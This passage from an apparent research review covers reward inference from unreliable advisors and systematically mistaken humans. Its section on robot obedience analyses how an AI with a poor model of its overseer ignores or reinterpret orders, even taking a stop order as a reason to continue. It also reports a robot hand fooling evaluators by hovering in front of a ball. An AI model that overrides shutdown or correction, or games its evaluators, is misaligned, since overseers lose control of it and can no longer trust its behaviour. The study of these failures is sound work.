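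Because these weights depend on trust, ordinary training would also change the trust values simply because the resulting weights improve the objective. To prevent this, the method splits the objective into two parts, both used in the same training step. One updates the reward network with the trust values held fixed, and the other updates the trust values with the reward differences held fixed.

The starting point determines the sign of the learned reward. The final layer of the network starts at zero, so at first every stretch of behaviour has the same reward. Every advisor starts with a trust of 0.01, which normalisation turns into 1. Since every Δ is zero, the first step doesn't change the trust values, but it does change the reward, with every advisor having equal influence. If three are honest and one is reversed, their combined effect is to move the reward towards the true one. Once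 the network ranks behaviour even roughly correctly, the honest advisors' trust stays positive and the reversed advisor's becomes negative, which improves the ranking further.

The extra weights were essential. In a simulated walking task with two reliable advisors, two noisy ones and one reversed one, the full method reached a reward of about 950, while a version without the weights stalled at about 550. Hosseini and colleagues also tried replacing signed trust with the probability that an advisor reports the true preference, as in Crowd-BT. That version reached about 850 and then became unstable.

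### The proof of the sign ambiguity

Take any reward function R and trust values α that fit the data, and replace them with −R and −α. The probability that an advisor prefers stretch 1 becomes

σ((−α)(−R₁ − (−R₂))) = σ(α(R₁ − R₂)).

Changing the sign of every reward and every advisor's α leaves the probability of each answer unchanged, because the minus signs cancel. For example, rewards of 3 and 1 with an α of 0.5 give a probability of σ(1) = 0.73, and so do rewards of −3 and −1 with an α of −0.5. Any set of answers is therefore equally likely under both versions, so more comparisons cannot distinguish them. But if R is the true reward, an agent that maximises −R looks for the worst behaviour it can find.

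Hosseini and colleagues also prove that, under two conditions, little else is ambiguous. The comparisons must link all the stretches of behaviour, directly or through intermediate ones. The advisors must be linked as well, where a link between two advisors is a pair of stretches that both have compared and whose rewards differ. Advisors with a trust of zero don't count towards either condition. Then any two solutions that fit the data equally well are related by

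R′ = aR + b and α′ = α / a,

for some constants b and a, where a is not zero. The normalisation of trust leaves only a = 1 and a = −1. The constant b is harmless, since only differences in reward affect the preferences.

The proof starts from the fact that an advisor's answers depend only on the product of α and the reward difference. If a second solution divides one advisor's α by some factor, it must multiply by the same factor every reward difference that advisor has judged. Two advisors who have judged the same pair must share that factor, because the pair has only one reward difference. Since shared pairs link all the advisors, directly or through other advisors, the factor must be the same for everyone.

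Without shared comparisons, each advisor can have its own sign ambiguity. Suppose Cleo compares only stretches A and B, and Dan compares only B and C. Dan's answers could come from an honest advisor, or from a consistently wrong one if the true order of B and C is reversed. Cleo's answers would be the same in both cases, so even if the learner knew that Cleo was honest, it could not tell whether Dan was.

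### Experiments with simulated advisors

Hosseini and colleagues simulated all the advisors in their experiments. The simplest tests involved recovering a reward function, without an agent. The researchers generated 500 stretches of behaviour, and each of four advisors compared 256 pairs that no other advisor saw. They repeated each test 200 times and counted a run as correct if the learned reward had a correlation above 0.5 with the true one.

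| Advisors | Correct direction, zero start | Correct direction, large random start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 noisy | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

With three reliable advisors and one reversed, the zero start led to average trust values of about 0.84 for the reliable advisors and −0.84 for the reversed one. With one reliable advisor and three reversed, the method still separated the two groups but trusted the reversed one. A large random start makes the method unreliable because the network already ranks the behaviours before it has seen any answers, and the method then trusts whichever advisors happen to agree with that ranking. The start doesn't have to be exactly zero, though. With moderate random differences in initial reward, about the size a standard network would begin with, the method still found the correct direction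 in at least 92% of runs.

These advisors had no comparisons in common, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. They were connected by the formula for the reward. It had only 16 adjustable numbers, so an answer from one advisor changed the predicted rewards of behaviour that only the others had seen. A large neural network may not connect advisors as tightly.

Hosseini and colleagues then tried all 66 ways to make up a group of ten from reliable, noisy and reversed advisors. When reliable advisors outnumbered reversed ones, the learned reward pointed in the correct direction in about 99% of runs. When the numbers were equal, the result was close to chance, and when there were more reversed advisors, the learned reward was backwards. They call the requirement a reliable majority, but reliable advisors don't need to be a majority of the whole group. Three can be enough against two reversed advisors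 and five noisy ones, although many noisy advisors make the outcome less certain when the numbers of reliable and reversed advisors are close.

Comparing the number of reliable and reversed advisors worked here because both groups were equally consistent and answered equally often. Suppose instead that three advisors are right 55% of the time and two are wrong 95% of the time. The reliable advisors are in the majority, but across all five, only 35% of answers are right on average. Since TriTrust's first step adds up everyone's answers, it would probably favor the wrong ones.

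Some tests combined three reliable advisors with a fourth whose reversal was weaker. The fourth either preferred worse behaviour less consistently or switched at random between honest and reversed answers. The reward came out in the correct direction every time. The less consistent advisors received negative trust in proportion to their consistency. Trust was near zero for an advisor who reversed half of its answers and slightly above zero for one who reversed a quarter. An ideal learner would choose the same, because answers reversed half the time carry no information and an advisor who reverses a quarter of its answers is still mostly right. None of the tests included an advisor who reversed, say, three quarters of its answers.

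The researchers then trained agents to control simulated robots using the advisors' preferences. They compared TriTrust with PEBBLE, which treats all preferences alike, and with two methods built to withstand wrong answers. RIME reduces the influence of comparisons that are probably wrong, and MCP mixes comparisons together to dilute the errors. Each test had four advisors and ten runs.

With one reversed advisor, TriTrust swept an object into a hole in about 85% of attempts, compared with 100% for an agent that received the true reward. RIME levelled off at about half of TriTrust's success rate, and PEBBLE and MCP stayed near zero. In a door-opening task, TriTrust kept a high success rate while PEBBLE's fell sharply. In a running task, TriTrust earned a reward of about 800, and the best alternative, RIME, earned about 570. The gaps were smaller when the fourth advisor was noisy instead of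 reversed. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that RIME and MCP weren't designed for an advisor who is always wrong. Neither method tracks who gave which answer, so the comparison shows the value of knowing the source of each answer as well as the value of reversing wrong answers.

The walking-task experiments varied the make-up of a group of five advisors and the number of comparisons. With two reliable and three noisy advisors and only 500 comparisons, the agent earned a reward of 263. Replacing one noisy advisor with a reversed one raised this to 533, the largest gain from four such replacements. In that case, advice that was always wrong was more useful than advice unrelated to the truth, as information theory would predict. The average gain across the four was 98, one replacement didn't help, and each figure is based on five runs. By 3,000 comparisons the advantage had disappeared,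 because the reliable advisors had supplied enough answers on their own.

The simulated advisors also suited the method unusually well. In the reward-recovery tests, a program generated their answers with the same formula that TriTrust assumes, using one fixed number per advisor. Real people may give reversed answers to some questions and not to others.

### Perfect and perfectly perverse planners

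An agent can infer a person's goal from their actions as well as from their preferences between behaviours. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the sign ambiguity appears here too, even if the agent can predict the person's every action.

They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions. The planner contains all of the person's skill and all of their mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). Now define a perverse planner, −p, that treats any reward as its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Give it the reward −R, and the result is

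(−p)(−R) = p(R).

For example, a perfect chess player who wants to win always makes the best move. A player who wants to lose, but always picks the move that serves this aim worst, makes the best move too. The two play identical games against every opponent, so watching more games doesn't help an observer tell which player wants to win.

A less artificial case is a hand of poker between Alice and Bob. Alice holds a full house, which loses only if Bob holds a pair of tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls his bet. Her call fits either of two goals that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want to win Bob's money and think the odds favor her, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think his confidence means he holds the tens.

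When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner p and the reward R. Adding two minus signs, which takes little code, turns any program for p and R into one for −p and −R, and the same addition turns a program for the second pair into one for the first. The shortest programs for the two pairs can therefore differ only slightly in length, and either may be the shorter one.

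A strict preference for short programs could still decide the result on a small difference in length. But that difference may have nothing to do with what the person wants. A program that searches for the largest value is as long as one that searches for the smallest, and "money is good" is as short as "money is bad". The result also depends on the programming language, since a language with a short abbreviation for one of the pairs would favour that pair.

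Preferring the simplest description has further problems if the planner can be anything at all. Three implausible descriptions are about as short as any that fit. In the first, the person wants nothing and acts out a fixed list of behaviours. In the second, the person wants to do exactly what they do. In the third, the person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and always acts against their own wants. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account of human wants and errors is longer than these, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. They offer this only as a conjecture, and it is weaker than the rest of their argument, since a long account might still be the shortest way to produce such complicated behaviour. The argument about minus signs doesn't depend on this conjecture.

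They conclude that the observer needs what they call normative assumptions, about what people want or how they err, that can't be learned from observation alone. People constantly make such assumptions about each other and often agree, so they must share some of them.

### Choosing an anchor

An anchor needs to provide less information for a group of advisors than for a single advisor. When the answers overlap enough, comparing them sorts the advisors into two camps, and the anchor is needed only to show which camp is honest.

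A few verified items can show which camp is probably honest. Suppose one camp's combined answer is right 95% of the time if the camp is honest and wrong 95% of the time if it isn't. One verified item then shifts the odds that the camp is honest by a factor of 19, and two that point the same way shift them by a factor of 361. In GLAD, the designer can fix the answers to known items in advance, and the model uses them to estimate the rest. But someone has to verify these items without relying on the advisors. Chen and colleagues suggest that where no expert is available, a pair can count as verified if more than ten annotators have compared it and at least 90% of them agree. In a crowd where nearly everyone is reversed, almost all of these pairs would be wrong.

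Observed rewards serve the same purpose if the agent can act and see the results. It could train one policy on R and another on −R, run each briefly and keep the one that does better. This requires some measure of success, such as whether the door is open at the end, and designers often turn to advisors because no such measure exists. Trying both policies is also unacceptable where the worst possible behaviour could do real harm.

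An assumption about the majority needs neither verified items nor trials. *Snorkel* (2017), which describes a system that combines labels from many imperfect sources, gives a guarantee of this kind. If n sources each label an item with probability p, and their average accuracy is c, the error rate of the combined labels is at most

e^(−2np²(c − ½)²),

provided that c is above one half. For 100 sources that label everything, the limit is 14% at an average accuracy of 60% and 0.03% at 70%. The formula gives the same 14% for an average accuracy of 40%, because of the square, but there most of the combined labels would be wrong. The assumption that c is above one half does all the work of choosing the sign.

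A learner can calculate how much confidence a majority deserves. For example, the learner might believe that each advisor has an 80% chance of being honest, independently of the others, and that reversed advisors are otherwise just as accurate. If the advisors' answers then split them into camps of three and one, the odds that the larger camp is honest are 4² = 16 to 1. The odds are the same for camps of six and four, because only the difference in size matters. For Cleo and Dan, the odds are even. Once the camps are clear, further answers from the same advisors don't improve these odds.

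The weak point is the assumption that the advisors' errors are independent. A badly worded instruction may have led all of them to give reversed answers, and their agreement would not rule this out. The advisors must also share a goal, since someone who disagrees with the majority may want something else.

Prior knowledge of a single advisor can take the place of a majority. If the learner knows that Cleo is honest, it can hold her trust value above zero, and the links between the advisors then fix the sign of every other advisor's trust value. An advisor known to be reversed, such as a sensor with crossed wires, works just as well. But the learner can't become more certain of the group's direction than it was of Cleo. If it was 90% sure of her at the start and no door ever opens, it will stay 90% sure however many rounds it plays.

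When the advisor is a program, the learner may be able to read its code. Armstrong and Mindermann give two versions of the code that Alice might be running in the poker game. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Alice can make the same call under either version, but the learner can tell the two goals apart by reading the code. This works only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents that. Labels in a program may be misleading, and a human brain has no labels.

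## When the person being served is systematically mistaken

When a machine serves a person, that person's wishes determine which action is correct, whereas the advisor's wishes had no such effect at the doors and the junction. The person's behaviour and instructions are the main evidence of what they want. If the person makes systematic mistakes, the machine has to separate the mistakes from the wishes, although it observes only their combined result.

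### Inferring what a person wants

Reward inference means estimating a person's reward function from their behaviour or feedback. To apply Bayes' rule, the agent needs a model of the person that gives the probability of each behaviour under each possible reward function. This model plays the same role as an advisor's table of errors, with reward functions as the rows and behaviours as the columns.

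Most methods fill in this table by assumption. Some assume the person always takes the best action. Others assume the person is Boltzmann-rational, meaning they take each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's value to them. If β is large, the person nearly always chooses the best action, and if β is zero, they choose at random. Neither assumption can describe someone who makes the same mistake every time.

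*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. An agent that knows people underestimate how long tasks take can infer that the student wanted to finish on time. An agent that attributes the delay to a weakness for short-term pleasures might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so the student can write it again.

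### When biased behaviour reveals more

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured how much people's biases help or hinder an agent in inferring their reward functions. They used simulated people because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check the agent's answer.

A rational planner can work out the value V of each state by repeating the Bellman update:

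V(s) ← max_a Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

For each action, the planner averages over the possible next states s′, adding the immediate reward r to the discounted value of the next state. The best action's average becomes the new value of s. Chan and colleagues created biased planners by altering one part of this equation at a time:

| Altered part | Bias | Effect on the planner |
|---|---|---|
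| The maximum over actions | Boltzmann rationality | Better actions are only more likely |
| Probabilities P | Optimism or pessimism | Good outcomes seem more or less likely than they are |
| Probabilities P | Illusion of control | The likeliest outcome seems almost certain |
| Reward r | Prospect bias | Large gains and losses shrink, and losses can weigh more |
| The sum of present and future reward | Extremal bias | The best moment counts instead of the total |
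| Discounting | Short-sightedness | Later rewards count for too little or not at all |

The test used 20 random decision problems, each with ten states and two actions. Three numbers with four possible values each determined the reward, giving 64 possible reward functions. A simulated person acted for 3, 15 or 30 steps. The agent had an exact model of the person's bias and applied Bayes' rule to its observations.

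With 30 steps, the agent learned more from a biased person than from a rational one at one or more strengths of every bias except prospect bias. The most informative person was an optimist. The second most informative had the opposite of an illusion of control and would treat a 90% chance as about 55%. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, made the inference harder. Since the comparison uses the most informative strength of each bias, a typical biased person may still be harder to learn from than a rational one.

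A bias can help an observer learn what someone wants, because a rational person may behave the same way whatever they want. In a small grid with a hole in the ice, a rational walker always detours around the hole to reach a large reward, whether a smaller reward nearby is worth 1 or nothing. A walker who plans only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward if it is worth anything, so their path shows whether they value it.

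Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation. A driver wants to move into the right-hand lane, which has two slower cars in it, but also wants to keep up speed. The agent must infer which of four weights the driver places on speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the two cars whatever the weight, so the agent gains almost no information. Drivers who plan three or five steps ahead merge if they care little about speed, but leave the road to overtake if they care a lot. Out of a possible 2 bits, the agent gains 1.00 from the three-step driver and 0.81 from the five-step driver. The choice between merging and overtaking would give these amounts if it split the four weights two and two for the three-step driver, and three and one for the five-step driver.

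Although the short-sighted driver drives worse, their behavior is better evidence about the weight, and an agent that has learned the weight can plan further ahead than the driver did. A second inference method, which produces a single estimate, also did better with the short-sighted drivers. However, Chan and colleagues started its search at the true answer, so it would probably be less accurate in practice.

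They also prove that the gap between how much rational and biased behaviour reveal about the reward can be as large as the number of possible rewards allows. Suppose one option is worth nothing and the other is worth some whole number from 1 to 64. A rational person always picks the second option, so their choices never reveal its value. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time if it is worth 1, 88% if it is worth 2, and 95% if it is worth 3. An observer can identify the value from this frequency, but may need a very long record to tell higher values apart, because the person picks the worthless option only about 7 times in 1,000 when the other is worth 5, and 2.5 times in 1,000 when it is worth 6.

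### Treating a bias as noise

These gains depend on the agent knowing the bias. Chan and colleagues also tested an agent that treated every person as Boltzmann-rational. Its inferences were sometimes so poor that it would have done better to keep its initial probabilities.

In a simplified case, a person is equally likely to want a nearby reward or a distant one, but is so short-sighted that they always walk to the nearby one. Under the correct model, the walk is equally likely whichever reward the person wants, so the agent stays at even odds after seeing it. Suppose that under the noisy model, the walk has a probability of 80% if the person wants the nearby reward and 20% if they want the distant one. Each walk then multiplies the odds in favour of the nearby reward by four, and after five walks they are 1,024 to 1. If the person wants the distant reward, more observation makes the agent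 more confident in the wrong answer.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines a related error, in which the agent is wrong about the options the person had. A shopper who cannot judge a cheaper product on its merits may buy the one in flashy packaging, and a robot that doesn't realise this will learn that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case the paper describes, the robot mistakes the person's feedback for the worst they could have given and moves strongly towards the opposite of what they want.

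A rough model of the bias may be enough to avoid the worst errors. When Chan and colleagues gave the agent the right type of bias but the wrong strength, it often did much better than with the noisy model. It also did better when it knew the person was short-sighted but was wrong about how, such as a fixed planning horizon instead of heavy discounting.

### Learning the biases from data

Designers rarely know which biases a person has, so the agent may need to learn them along with the reward. Behaviour alone can't separate the two, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed with their perverse planner. Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person is close to rational or that the agent already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

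The agent models the person's planning with a neural network structured like the Bellman update. If it knows the person's goals in some tasks, it trains the network to reproduce their behaviour in those tasks. It then holds the network fixed and searches for the rewards that would explain their behaviour in the remaining tasks. If it knows none of the goals, it first trains the network on simulated rational behaviour, then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

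Shah and colleagues tested both methods on 14-by-14 grids with 12 kinds of simulated people. The table shows what share of the maximum reward an agent could collect by acting on the inferred rewards. The exact planner in the second column solves the Bellman equation without a trained network.

| Person | Exact planner, assumes rationality | Network, assumes rationality | Network, assumes random mistakes | Network trained on the person's known goals |
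|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 98.1% | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% |
| Short-sighted | 87.5% | 82.8% | 77.0% | 81.0% |
| Overconfident | 97.5% | 87.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 8.7% | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% |
| Overconfident, with random mistakes | 8.7% | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% |
| Average of all 12 | 71.9% | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% |

On average, learning a person's biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones. Shah and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the network's imprecision outweighs this benefit, because with a rational person an exact planner recovers about 98% of the reward and their networks only about 87%. The full results favor learning more than this comparison does, since the exact planner fails almost completely with some people who make random mistakes, and its average is well below the trained network's. A fairer comparison would use an exact planner that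 also allows for random mistakes, which they did not test.

The method without known goals averaged about 86%, but it depended on starting from rational behaviour. Without that start, training the network and the rewards together earned 2.6%. Yet this version predicted a rational person's moves in new grids better, getting 72% right instead of 64%. An agent can therefore predict a person well while being badly wrong about what they want, so predictive accuracy is a poor test of whether it has inferred their rewards correctly.

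### How accurate the model must be

No model of a real person will be exact, so it matters whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that it can. For any problem with a continuous range of actions and any set of observations, they can construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour differs arbitrarily little from the model, but whose reward the agent gets badly wrong.

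The construction changes the person's behaviour only for the exact actions the agent happened to observe. For example, a person with one particular goal might be a billion times as likely as the model predicts to choose an action from a tiny interval. If the interval is small enough, the person's overall behaviour is almost indistinguishable from the model's predictions. But when the agent observes an action from that interval, it fails to recognise nearly conclusive evidence for the goal. Real biases are unlikely to be concentrated on the observed actions in this way.

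Hong and colleagues also prove that, under a condition called strong log-concavity, the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the error in the model of the person. A better model therefore guarantees a smaller maximum error. Roughly, the condition requires that if an action becomes less attractive as some reward rises, it doesn't become attractive again as that reward rises further. They acknowledge that even some simple navigation problems violate the condition.

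They then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate these players and had an agent infer the pad's position from the imitator's flights. As they changed the agent's model of the pilot from near-perfect to more like the imitator, the agent's error shrank, and they saw no sign that a slightly wrong model led to a terrible estimate. This is encouraging, but the pad's position is a single number, and most human goals are harder to describe.

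Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reject the way Hong and colleagues measure error. By ordinary distance, a reward of 0.01 for some outcome is very close to a reward of −0.01, but one agent would seek the outcome and the other would avoid it. Skalse and Abate use a distance that is zero only if two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. This measure is more relevant for an agent that will act on its inference, because it captures such reversals however small the numbers are. They also object that the earlier proof assumes a single best-fitting reward function, which most real problems lack. They find that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward.

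### Evaluators who misjudge what happened

People also teach machines by judging their behaviour, and they can judge wrongly because they misperceive what the machine did. In a 2017 case, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was learning to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes hovered between the camera and the ball, and evaluators approved when they mistook this for a grasp. Ordinary training treats this approval as a reward for hovering.

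Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose crediting it to what the evaluator believed had happened. If the agent knows that the evaluator saw a grasp, it can learn that grasping is good. Their model describes each piece of behaviour by a list of features. Let λ be the features that are really present, ε those the evaluator believes are present, and R the value the evaluator places on each feature. Then

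feedback = Σ ε × R, and true value = Σ λ × R,

where both sums run over the features. The agent knows ε and the feedback, solves the first equation for R, and uses R in the second.

In one example, an evaluator judges computer code by four features, including whether it has a security flaw. Suppose the evaluator misses the flaw in a valid piece of code and gives it +2, and has never noticed a flaw in any other code. The agent can infer that validity is worth 2, but the value of a flaw doesn't appear in any of its equations, so a reward function that gives security flaws a positive value fits the feedback as well as the correct one.

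One more judgement can be enough to correct the first score. If the evaluator spots the flaw in another valid piece of code and gives it −3, a flaw must be worth −5, so the agent can change the first piece's score from +2 to −3. Lang and Forré prove that the feedback determines the true values if the evaluator's beliefs about the examples, taken together, cover every combination of features that can occur. The evaluator may often overlook flaws, but must notice each kind at least sometimes.

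The hard part is finding out what the evaluator believes. Lang and Forré suggest using an AI model's internal representations for both lists of features. One version of the model would process the complete behaviour. The second would either process what the evaluator saw after being prompted to think like a typical human evaluator, or be an earlier, less capable version. The agent would learn the values from the second version's representations and apply them to the first's. Lang and Forré call the proposal preliminary and have not tested it. A model that can imitate a person's answers may not represent the situation internally as that person does.

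If the evaluator's only limitation is a restricted view, the designer can take the simpler step of training the reward model on the same camera image the evaluator saw, then letting it judge the complete scene. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes another approach, a 2020 method by Gong and Zhang that infers a person's reward function together with their mistaken beliefs about how the environment works.

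### Correcting systematic errors in preference data

Developers commonly train language models on people's choices between two answers. Random errors in these choices mostly weaken the signal. If 70% of people prefer an answer and a fifth of the labels flip at random, 62% of the labels still favour it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a rater's condition while working can instead push many raters' choices in the same direction. Suppose it raises the share who choose one style of answer from 50% to 60%. In the usual model, the difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds, so training adds ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 to the reward for that style. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would measure the 0.41 more precisely but not remove it.

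*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adjusts β, the Boltzmann rationality parameter for how rational the training program assumes a person to be, when the person's choice is probably biased. A lower β gives the choice less influence on the learned reward, and a negative β would reverse that influence, as signed trust does for a whole advisor. The adjustment improved the learned reward even when the program detected biased choices imperfectly.

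Another remedy, also used for language-model judges, corrects many biased labels with a few accurate ones. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) extends this idea to training and allows the two sets of labels to cover different kinds of answers.

Before correcting people, a developer should check that they are actually wrong. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used pairs of answers that isolated superficial features to test models that had learned to predict human preferences. The models contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of the tests. On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with the models' preferences but −0.12 with people's, so the models favoured features that people slightly disliked. An agent that trusted such a model would treat sound human judgements as mistakes. Further training on examples that penalised the superficial features reduced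 the problem.

### Orders from a mistaken person

An instruction is also evidence of what a person wants. An agent that thinks the person is mistaken may therefore conclude that they want something other than what they asked for. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyses when a robot should act on that conclusion. In the paper's model, a person and a robot have the same goal, but only the person knows what it is. In each round the person orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or does what it infers would serve the person better.

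A robot with a correct model of the person provably does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and the two do equally well only if the person is perfectly rational. An obedient robot repeats every mistake in its orders, while a robot that infers the person's goal can use the sensible orders to recognise the bad ones. The more irrational the person is, the greater the inferring robot's eventual advantage, but the longer it takes to gain it. As this robot learns, it becomes less obedient, until it follows only the orders that are optimal.

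Milli and colleagues then gave the robot incorrect models, and some of the errors were harmless. If the robot chooses the reward function that makes the orders most probable, a wrong but positive value of β multiplies all its estimated rewards by the same positive number, so it acts as before. A negative β, which would describe a person who tends to order the worse action, would reverse the sign of every estimate.

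A missing feature does more damage. A heating robot might be able to set a room to 18, 20 or 22 degrees but assume that people want it either as warm or as cold as possible. It would then treat every order for 20 degrees as a mistake, because no goal it can represent makes 20 degrees the best choice. In simulations, robots with missing features obeyed too little and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Those with unnecessary features still did better than robots that always obeyed, although they obeyed more than they needed to.

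Milli and colleagues suggest a check for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders, but for each one it also works out what it would have done had that been the only order it received. With an adequate model, it should nearly always agree with a single order. If the robot often disagrees, it keeps obeying. In simulations, the check helped robots with missing features and did not hurt the others in the long run. But the check suits people who are usually right. A robot that correctly reversed a consistently wrong person's orders would disagree with each order taken alone, fail the check and keep obeying.

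The danger is greatest when the order is to stop. Suppose a robot is 90% sure that its action is good, a success gains as much as a mistake loses, and its overseer tells it to stop. If the robot thinks the overseer's judgement is right 95% of the time, the probability that its action is good falls to 32%, and it stops. If it thinks the overseer is right 80% of the time, the probability is still 69%, so it carries on. If it thinks the overseer is right only 20% of the time, the order raises its confidence to 97%. It then treats the order as a reason to continue, and a second order to stop would raise its confidence further.

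One reason for robots to infer what people want, instead of simply obeying, is that some orders are mistakes. Milli and colleagues give the example of a child who accidentally switches a self-driving car to manual. But an obedient robot's errors are limited to the orders it receives, while an inferring robot with a bad model can do things that no one would have ordered. The same bad model may also have led the inferring robot to conclude that its overseer is usually wrong. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now they should "err on the side of obedience".

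Later work on robots that refuse orders has looked for a position between the two. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023) considers a robot in a care home where a resident with a mental condition asks for a knife in the dining room. The robot has to weigh the resident's autonomy against everyone's safety, and should suggest another solution if it can. *When Robots Say No* (2025) has people rate a robot's possible responses to an order to lift an overloaded crate. The robot can obey, refuse and express concern, or refuse and offer to fetch a dolly.

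An open refusal is safer than a silent reinterpretation, because the person learns about the disagreement and can respond. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) adds that the user should be able to override the machine's objection through a chain of command. When the order is to stop, this override has to be a fixed rule outside the robot's inference. If the robot treated it as more advice from an unreliable overseer, the override could make the robot more likely to continue.

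### Errors and disagreements

All these methods assume that a person who chooses badly has made a mistake, but the person may simply want something else. A woman might drive to work along the coast, which takes ten minutes longer than the motorway, because she wrongly believes it is faster or because she likes looking at the sea. Her driving is the same either way, but a navigation system that sends her along the motorway would help her in the first case and take away something she values in the second.

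In Lang and Forré's terms, a person who is mistaken about means has a faulty ε, which represents what they believe is present, while a person with different values has a different R. An evaluator who approves code with a security flaw may have missed the flaw, or may know that the code will never leave a test machine.

Among the biases Chan and colleagues list, optimism and the illusion of control alter the probabilities in the Bellman equation, and evidence could show the person that those probabilities are wrong. Prospect bias and short-sightedness alter how much the person cares about losses or about the future, which no fact about the world can refute. Preferences can more reasonably be called mistaken when they conflict with each other. Shah and colleagues describe people who would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, but who take the $100 when day 30 arrives. Even then, an agent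 that follows the earlier preference is making a choice on the person's behalf.

Reversing a dissenter's votes is especially risky in a group. Suppose three people in an office like it warm and a fourth likes it cool. A system that learns one reward function for everyone, and a trust score for each person that can be positive or negative, will give the fourth person a negative score. Their votes for a cooler room then count as votes for a warmer one, which is worse for them than having their votes ignored.

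This system fits the data well, because an opposite taste and a reversed error produce the same comparisons. Hosseini and colleagues mention two methods that better account for dissenting views. Crowd-PrefRL can identify minority viewpoints when everyone has judged the same behaviours, and PrefMoE learns several reward functions instead of one. But the designer can't determine from a minority viewpoint or a second reward function whose wishes the agent should serve. Hong and colleagues call this an open problem for reward learning in general.

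Often the best way to tell an error from a disagreement is to give the person the missing information and let them choose again. If the driver switches to the motorway on learning the travel times, she was mistaken about the means. If she stays on the coast road, she probably has another reason, though she may just not believe the figures. An evaluator can look at the robot hand from a second camera, and an office worker can say whether they meant "cooler". Letting the person decide avoids the paternalism that *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF* warns of when a language model overrules explicit feedback. The test takes time, however, and an agent that continues a disputed action in the meantime is already acting as if the person were wrong.

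## Consistently wrong advisors outside simulations

Researchers built most of the consistently wrong advisors in these experiments by flipping a program's answers. *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence*, a 2007 essay by the rationality and AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives a reason to expect few such advisors in ordinary life. Getting nearly every yes-or-no question wrong takes as much knowledge as getting nearly every one right, because someone who knows nothing will be right about half the time. Yudkowsky compares foolishness to a broken engine, which can't drive a car backwards at 200 miles an hour, however broken it is.

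### Why ignorance cannot be reversed

Information theory supports the argument, because advice can't carry more information about the prize than the advisor's evidence does. An advisor who is wrong nine times in ten provides 0.53 bits per round, so their evidence must carry at least that much. With the same evidence, they could have been right nine times in ten by naming the other door. An advisor with no evidence provides no information, and when the doors are equally likely they will be right half the time, however they pick one.

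An advisor can have a bad record by chance. If 10,000 people guess the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions, about two of them will get at least 18 wrong, and their next answers will be no more informative than a coin flip. A learner who picks the worst advisor from a large group therefore has to test that person again on new questions.

The philosopher Piovarchy (2023), in *How I learned to stop worrying and ignore unwelcome epistemic company*, explains why people whose answers can be reversed to get the right ones seem more common than they are. A clueless person scores close to 0% on open questions, such as who the current president is, but about 50% on yes-or-no questions. Anyone who has watched them fail the open questions may expect them to get the yes-or-no questions wrong too.

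Piovarchy also argues that nobody with coherent beliefs can be wrong no matter how a question is phrased. For example, an advisor might believe that Northtown is larger than Southtown when it is actually smaller. The advisor would wrongly say yes if asked whether Northtown is larger, but would correctly say no if asked whether the towns are the same size. A learner who reversed the second answer would be mistaken. To be wrong both times, the advisor would have to believe both that Northtown is larger and that the towns are the same size.

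So the learner has to know which of the advisor's answers to reverse, and Piovarchy doubts that anyone who knows this much still needs the advisor. That seems too pessimistic for a learner who gets feedback. It can find the direction of the error on questions it can check, then apply the same correction to similar questions it can't.

### Mistaking ignorance for error

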